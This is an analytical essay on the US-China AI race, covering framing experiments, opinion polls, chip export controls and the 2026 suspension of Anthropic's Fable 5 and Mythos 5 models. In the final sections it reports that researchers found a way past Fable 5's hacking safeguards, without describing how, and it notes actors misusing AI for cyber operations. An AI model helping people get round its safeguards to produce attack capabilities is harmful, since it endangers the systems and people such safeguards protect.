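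Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share most of these worries and add that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They are less sure about a preventive war, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

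Futerman has separately criticized Aschenbrenner, drawing on Nathan Sears's finding that efforts to protect humanity as a whole tended to fail when great powers treated the danger as a matter of national security. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner encourages the same treatment of AI by presenting a national race as inevitable and barely considering a pause, and that this helps bring the race about. It is fair to criticize Aschenbrenner for neglecting alternatives, but the historical argument is weaker, because hostility between great powers could have caused both the national security language and the failures. Aschenbrenner also takes the shared danger seriously, but he expects a national lead to be the way to deal with it.

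### Where the argument fails for terrorists

The discussion so far concerns China. If the argument is applied to terrorists instead, premise 1 remains plausible, since some of them would certainly misuse advanced AI. But premise 2 is no longer plausible, because racing doesn't take any capabilities away from terrorists, and a small group with no territory is hard to deter.

To repair the argument, Aschenbrenner suggests that the leading country could use its power to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as he says the United States did with nuclear weapons. His main example of the danger is North Korea, which, according to American assessments, runs a biological weapons programme but has limited ability in genetic engineering. A stolen superintelligence might remove that limit.

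But the nuclear case doesn't show that a lead over the main rival makes such a system work. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet atomic test. The American and Soviet governments still distrusted each other, but both wanted fewer nuclear states. A similar system for AI would also have to restrict what American developers release, which conflicts with the Trump administration's support for models that anyone can download.

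Evidence of misuse can also count against racing. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described people in China, Russia and Iran using Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, along with five cases that could support the development of biological weapons. An article in Business Standard treats these findings as a reason to regulate American AI more strictly.

### Does talk of misuse cause the race?

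Some scholars think the language of racing is dangerous in itself. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for decisive advantage distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led AGI effort would require.

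The article also describes how useful the story has been to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on American companies would help Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

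Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion. This doesn't make the argument wrong. He may have invested because he believed it, and an official can judge its premises without knowing who profits. Transformer is not a detached observer either. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

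Officials have used the same language to justify opposite policies, which is a better reason to doubt that the language drives policy. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to beat China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States would win by spreading its technology as widely as possible, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Both sides feared China, so that fear cannot explain why they chose differently.

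People can also argue for racing with little mention of misuse. Transformer traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Language models were of little use to attackers then. Trump's 2026 slogan is about winning and does not mention misuse.

The United States and China also have real reasons to compete. They disagree about Taiwan, both have large armed forces, and AI has obvious military uses. They would probably compete in AI even if nobody described it as a weapon in the wrong hands. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) criticizes AI companies' rhetoric but agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead.

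Still, two countries can compete in AI without rushing to superintelligence or dropping safety rules, and language could matter most in whether they choose to do so. Werner thinks presenting AI as an existential contest with China is practically the only way for laboratories to win government resources from both American parties. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Both opinions are informed, but neither Werner nor Sacks compares similar proposals made with and without the China argument.

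At least one important proposal failed even though supporters said the United States needed it to beat China. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in May 2025, but, as Abiri notes, the ban never became law.

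## Whether threat framing changes public opinion

If threat framing increases public support for an AI race, people who hear about a rival's AI should become more willing to race than people who don't. Researchers can test this by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the messages.

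### An arms race experiment from 2018

The closest test predates ChatGPT. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe described an experiment with American adults. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 who matched the population by age, gender, race and education (GovAI, 2019).

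All of them read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter read nothing else. The rest also read one of three messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

- The nationalist message says that some military and technology leaders want far more government spending to keep the United States ahead. It quotes a leaked security memo, which compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project and warns that China may win.
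- The war-risks message says that both countries may rush to deploy military AI they do not fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate quickly and involve nuclear weapons. It quotes Elon Musk, who calls national competition over AI the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gives the same warning about accidents, but quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and also thought researchers could create it for the good of the world.

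Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
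|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the opening | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risks (Musk) | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

The nationalist message, the closest to threat framing, did not increase support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that their messages did little to change people's preferences, except for the war-risks message, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

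The 27% figure is a relative drop in the average agreement score. The share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average. Average agreement was about 0.61 without an extra message and about 0.45 with the war-risks message, which is roughly 27% lower, or about a sixth of a point on a scale four points wide.

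Even this small effect is hard to interpret. The Hawking message has the same paragraph about accidents but did not change support for military investment, so that paragraph alone can't explain the result. Musk's talk of a world war may have frightened people, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have reassured them. The effect could also be due to chance, since testing three messages on two statements gives six chances to find a difference.

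The comparison group had also read the sentence about the arms race, so the experiment could not show whether that sentence alone had already alarmed everybody. It tested only whether a stronger nationalist argument has any further effect once people have heard that a race is under way, and in 2018 the argument apparently had none.

People also didn't treat arming and cooperating as alternatives. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. It was somewhat stronger, at −0.12, among those who read the war-risks message, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

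Some evidence suggests that a rival's behaviour affects public opinion more than these messages did. In a 2018 Brookings survey by Darrell West, which GovAI cites, more respondents supported using AI in warfare if adversaries were developing it. But accepting a weapon if an enemy is building one is different from being persuaded by a politician that the enemy is building it.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

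*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, found a link between fear of AI and support for its military use. In January 2026, the researchers surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

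Before collecting the data, Jungherr and colleagues registered a prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of military AI. They found the opposite, though the relationship was weak. On seven-point scales, people who rated AI's risks one point higher were 0.10 points more supportive on average, after allowing for their other attitudes, age, gender and education. The corresponding figure was 0.45 for believing that AI benefits society and 0.17 for hawkishness, meaning a readiness to use military force. When they put the predictors on a common scale, the figures were 0.13 for risk and 0.63 for benefits.

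One explanation they suggest follows the logic of the security dilemma. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but expects other states to build military AI anyway, may decide that their own country needs it too. Alternatively, people who worry a lot about AI may think it is important, and so expect it to be useful to armies.

Neither explanation establishes a framing effect, because the survey didn't show anyone a message about risk. People who follow news about AI might be more aware of both its dangers and its military value, which would produce the correlation even if fear hadn't changed anyone's mind about weapons. Or support could cause the fear, if people who already favour military AI pay more attention to what it can do. Some respondents may also tend to give high scores whatever the question. Researchers would have to raise or lower fear in randomly chosen people to find out whether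 it increases support.

The survey also measured broader concerns than fear of adversaries. Its four risk questions were about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters by political parties, and threats to humanity's existence. Only the question on voters is about misuse, and none mentions a foreign state or terrorists.

Other results from the same survey fit the security-dilemma explanation rather poorly. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more supportive of military AI, although one would expect them to see less need for it. Distrust of Russia went with higher support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, which looks like a response to a threat. But trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. If fear of China were driving American support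 for military AI, there should have been some sign of it in the American results. Jungherr and colleagues do, however, cite other research that links perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support for military AI.

### Leadership and what people would give up for it

Polls on the race with China seem to contradict each other, largely because their questions differ. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% answered 10. The scores were almost the same for how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND, an American research organization, paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

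People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND took this to mean that worry about China reflects general views of the country rather than fears about AI. If so, warnings about what China could do with AI may add little to existing public hostility toward the country.

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a later poll, a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, at 54% against 34%. The 43% is not directly comparable with the earlier poll's 72%, because a score of 6 out of 10 is a much easier test than "very important". Respondents were three times as likely to think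 China was ahead as to think the United States was, so the modest interest in leading does not come from a belief that America has already won.

These questions mention no downside to American leadership. The polling company Change Research included one when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. It asked them to choose between stricter rules for AI, even if this might give China the lead, and avoiding such rules to protect the American position. A majority chose stricter rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less favourable than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The result was similar in March 2025, when the company asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Most people in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's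 lead and slow China down. Swartz says they held both priorities and mostly chose safety when they had to pick.

In March 2026, Semafor reported a poll that also pointed towards safety, but the poll compared support for different issues and didn't make respondents choose between them (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The sponsor was the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include actors, musicians and writers with a direct interest in AI and copyright. The result is consistent with Change Research's, but it can't show how much of a technological lead people would give up.

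Wording matters even when the subject is regulation rather than China. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety and security standards when the alternative was no regulation. The standards option explicitly included preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons and preventing AI from evading human control, so the result does not show how much the reference to misuse contributed.

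Security language may appeal more to one party than the other. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national security testing, while 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. More Republicans than Democrats also supported export controls (72% to 61%), but slightly more Democrats supported keeping AI from American adversaries (77% to 74%). These proposals differ in content as well as wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of framing.

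### What newer experiments tested

The largest recent experiment on AI regulation varied the policies themselves. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. They combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

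In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, and this preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or policing. The preference was clear in the United States but not statistically significant in China. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. The experiment suggests that people do not abandon safety just because the subject is military. However, it introduced the topic with balanced accounts of benefits and risks, and nobody had to choose between safety and staying ahead of a named rival.

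Framing can change which AI policies people support in areas other than national security. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to spread the technology. But messages about energy or pollution are very different from messages about an enemy, so the result may not apply to threat framing.

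None of these experiments isolates misuse framing. A suitable experiment could give participants the same account of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital and change only the culprit: a criminal gang, the Chinese government, or an AI acting against its operators' wishes. A comparison group would read about something unrelated. Researchers could then ask both sets of participants whether they support faster development, chip controls, compulsory testing and talks with China. If the Chinese version increased support for speed and the criminal version increased support for testing, that would be direct evidence for the second step in the critics' argument. Until someone runs such a study, claims that talk of misuse makes the public want either a race or safeguards are mostly guesswork.

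### Public opinion and elite opinion

Officials could still pursue an AI race without public demand for it. In March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, focused on overriding state regulation. Three months later, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI. Public preferences evidently did not determine the administration's position.

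Politicians of both parties also talk about the race in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said America should beat China, and Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Transformer traces the Biden administration's strategy of using chips to hold China back to those beliefs.

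This makes elite opinion the more likely route from threat framing to policy, but the evidence is only a sequence of events and some quotations. Officials who already wanted to contain China might have adopted these ideas because they suited that goal. None of the experiments above tested messages on legislators or their staff. Lundgren and Tallberg found that "elite" respondents favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but they defined elites as people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, most of whom don't make policy.

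The public may matter more as a limit on what leaders can do. Most Americans want both AI leadership and safety rules, so a president can find support for either by emphasizing it. Public support for a deal with Beijing could be harder to win. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compared parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation were more trusting, even of the rival government.

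## Export controls on chips and on models

American officials can set export controls on AI without much public support. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical knowledge companies need a licence to send abroad, and it can change those decisions without a vote in Congress. BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In June 2026 it used the same system to cut off access to two American AI models.

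### What chip controls do

Developers need thousands of specialized chips to train a leading AI model, and many more to serve it to customers. Only Nvidia and AMD, both American, produce the chips behind the leading models, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure*. Washington can therefore limit how much computing power a rival has. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would have to train smaller models or train more slowly, and they could run fewer copies of each model. The number of copies matters for security because an intelligence agency is more dangerous with ten thousand AI agents working against foreign networks than with five hundred.

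China could escape the limit by making its own chips, so BIS also restricts the machines that make them. BIS issued its first broad rules in October 2022 to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernize its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. So the main fear was what a rival state might do with AI it had built itself. Chip controls do little to stop terrorists and fraudsters, who can subscribe to somebody else's model or download one that runs on a handful of chips.

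Chip controls also do little to prevent distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. But Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and even proof that they copied would not show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying rather than from its developers' own work.

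### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing chips that fell just below the limits, so in October 2023 BIS dropped its limit on how fast chips exchange data and began to consider processing power relative to a chip's size. It also restricted sales to the overseas operations of Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while still supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

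Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed the sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, and officials also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips, as Sims reported in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which is more advanced, though not Nvidia's best. Between then and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by a House committee.

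Meanwhile, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, so they rented time on them in other countries, which seemed to be legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's calculations per second with their precision. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to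 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence even if it installed the chips years ago. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule also covers a workaround in which someone else trains a model on rented chips and then supplies it to the Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

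The new threshold is small compared with the sales to China. If the 900,000 approved chips were all as powerful as the H200, they would provide about 1,200 times as much computing power as the threshold. The approved chips may not all be delivered, and the new rule requires a licence for the service rather than banning it outright. Even so, it is strange to restrict rented chips more tightly than sold ones. The United States can pressure a data centre in Singapore to cut off a customer who misuses its chips, but it has much less influence over chips that Chinese buyers own.

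### Fear of China and the sale of chips

Officials made these reversals without changing their minds about whether China was a threat. In July 2025, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 and, in its AI Action Plan, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Bonnie Jenkins, who was responsible for arms control at the State Department under Biden, sees this kind of policy as contradictory. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) complain that America is building data centres to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips to catch up.

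Defenders of the sales deny any contradiction. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and other business figures close to Trump argue that selling American chips to China weakens Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Nvidia earns money from the sales, but the argument could still be right.

I think the argument for selling American chips to China to keep it dependent on them is weak on timing. A chip sold today adds to China's computing power at once, whereas dependence would hold China back only later, and only if Chinese companies bought fewer domestic chips as a result. Selling the chips may make sense if the rivalry lasts for decades, but it makes much less sense if AI becomes militarily decisive within a few years, because China would already have the chips it needed.

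So threat framing alone does not settle chip policy, because people who agree that China is dangerous can still expect different things from AI.

Commercial and security interests can also divide a government. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of a split within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that the government was investigating over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

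A specific fear may have changed policy in the Megaspeed affair, more plausibly by helping the supporters of an existing proposal to win than by prompting a new one. *The New York Times* reported the suspicions on 29 October, and the administration announced its new rule eighteen days later, according to The Straits Times' *AI, spies and Jensen Huang*. The company then went onto the blacklist. Lawyers had long been expecting the rule, and officials are unlikely to have written the 132 pages that came with it in eighteen days. The midterm elections, in which voters showed their unhappiness with the AI industry, may also have helped the proposal's supporters.

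### Would a wider lead make AI safer?

Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, often argue that a country further ahead has more room to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a lead in general. On this view, fear of a rival increases the safety margin, whereas critics expect it to reduce the margin.

Export controls can give the United States more time to work on safety only if they reduce China's computing power, the reduction slows Chinese models, and American developers or officials use the extra time for that work. Chinese companies' chip rentals in Southeast Asia are some evidence for the first step, since the companies probably would not have rented so many chips there if they could have got all they wanted at home. But the rentals also show that they could still get a lot of computing power. Distillation weakens the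 second step, because a developer that trains its model on another model's outputs can make up for some of its shortage of chips.

The third step depends on what those in the lead choose to do. A lead makes it possible to pause without falling behind, but a developer can also use it to win customers, and a government can use it to build up its military.

Opponents think controls make China build its own chip industry faster and convince Beijing that Washington is hostile. The controls' effect is hard to isolate because China had already announced in 2017, five years before the first broad chip rules, that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Beijing would probably have wanted its own chips anyway. Still, a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to use worse domestic ones.

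The evidence of retaliation is clearer. On 29 September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced new export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for electronics. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, both sides suspended their measures, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). This looks like the retaliation that a security dilemma would predict, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the US rule caused China's controls. The critics' argument also depends on the rival speeding up its AI development. This episode isn't evidence of that, because China responded with a trade restriction and then reached a bargain with the United States.

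Controls might also do harm by strengthening the belief in a race. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats that belief as a greater danger than falling behind. On this view, a control could widen the American lead and still reduce safety if it frightened Americans more than the lead reassured them.

How much time the United States has depends on the size of its lead, which no single figure measures. According to CNAS, observers still see America as ahead at the frontier of AI, but a country can lead at the frontier and be nearly level with a rival elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic tested several models on a set of software flaws that its own Fable 5 had found, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 as more effective than any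 other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If both claims are right, China had caught up on routine security work but not on the most dangerous kind.

Those comparisons come from one American company and concern one skill. They also don't measure the lead in months, which anyone hoping to use it for a pause would need to know. A country two years ahead could halt for six months and keep most of its lead, but a country only three months ahead would fall into second place.

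### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models that ran on Anthropic's servers and that customers used over the internet. Anthropic had released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests related to hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend software and infrastructure. The main events were these:

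- 2 June: President Trump issued an executive order on AI security, which set up voluntary testing of new models. His administration had planned a 90-day review window but cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order ruled out compulsory licensing.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
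- 11 June: Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's own researchers had found the weakness. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic.
- 12 June: After about 24 hours of talks, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.
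- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government.
- 26 June: Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the order. Users regained Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The legal argument for doing so relies on the controls covering technology as well as physical goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, even though nothing has crossed a border. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and without consulting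 the public. So if Fable 5 is controlled technology, and answering a foreigner's question "releases" it, Anthropic needs a licence to answer.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds the claim about release very doubtful. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is merely having potential access to it. A release usually means handing over something like source code. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. The argument is much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly.

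The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so itself.

The government could answer that distillation turns access into a release. If a Chinese laboratory can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then giving it the answers is a little like giving it the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. The mere possibility of laborious copying should therefore not make access to an AI model a release either. I find this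 persuasive as a reading of the rules.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that some individual answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, count as controlled technology because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This argument would fit the fear of misuse more closely. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

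Lutnick's order was broader than the reason he gave for it. He told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited applies to such services in a fixed list of countries, but his order covered every foreign person. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" and pointed out that it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

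Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, argued that Lutnick's order went beyond any power Congress had given him. It also argued that a model's answers are informational material, which Congress has protected from some other trade restrictions. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint. The withdrawal ended the immediate harm to Legion but left open whether a later secretary could issue a similar order.

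BIS faced a similar question in November with its rule on rented chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power is a service not covered by export rules. For chips, BIS can at least argue that it is setting conditions on exported hardware. It could not argue this for Fable 5, because no such hardware was involved.

### How serious was the weakness?

The two sides described the discovery very differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The talks ended with a 90-minute deadline to take down the models.

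In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker might exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

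If those tests are sound, the weakness gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But there was also a reasonable case for alarm, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and only the safeguards kept ordinary users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A small breach could have been the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic admitted that it expected someone to eventually find a way past the safeguards that worked across a wide range of tasks, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one.

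An independent assessment might have resolved this. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. It also worked with the government on tests before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick which evaluations he had relied on, whether other available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. When Lutnick withdrew the order, it was still unclear what had changed his mind, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

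Some observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies support this suspicion. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back its main competitor, so fear of misuse was probably at least part of the motive.

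### A delay for misuse, not for misalignment

The June order stopped the deployment of an advanced model on security grounds, even though the administration that issued it opposed AI regulation and talked constantly about beating China. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The delay was a safety margin, meant to give defenders time.

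But officials had reduced another safety margin that same month by cutting the planned testing window from 90 days to 30. They apparently worried more about losing to China when the danger was general, and more about misuse when Amazon reported a specific weakness in one product. The lead over China can't have changed much in ten days, so it doesn't explain the difference. If this pattern is typical, a wider lead may do less for safety than supporters of chip controls hope, because officials will use the extra time for safety only after a specific warning.

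Improvised action also creates problems. Those who lost access included people who used the models to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, argued that the order also angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A company that expects such treatment might test its models more carefully before release, or it might become reluctant to report weaknesses, since a report about Fable 5 led to the shutdown within two days.

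Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an agency that would review AI models for security risks and choose remedies to match. He argues that without one, the government ended up taking one technology company's word over another's. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Both proposals would help the government justify a delay while making it harder to abuse that power.

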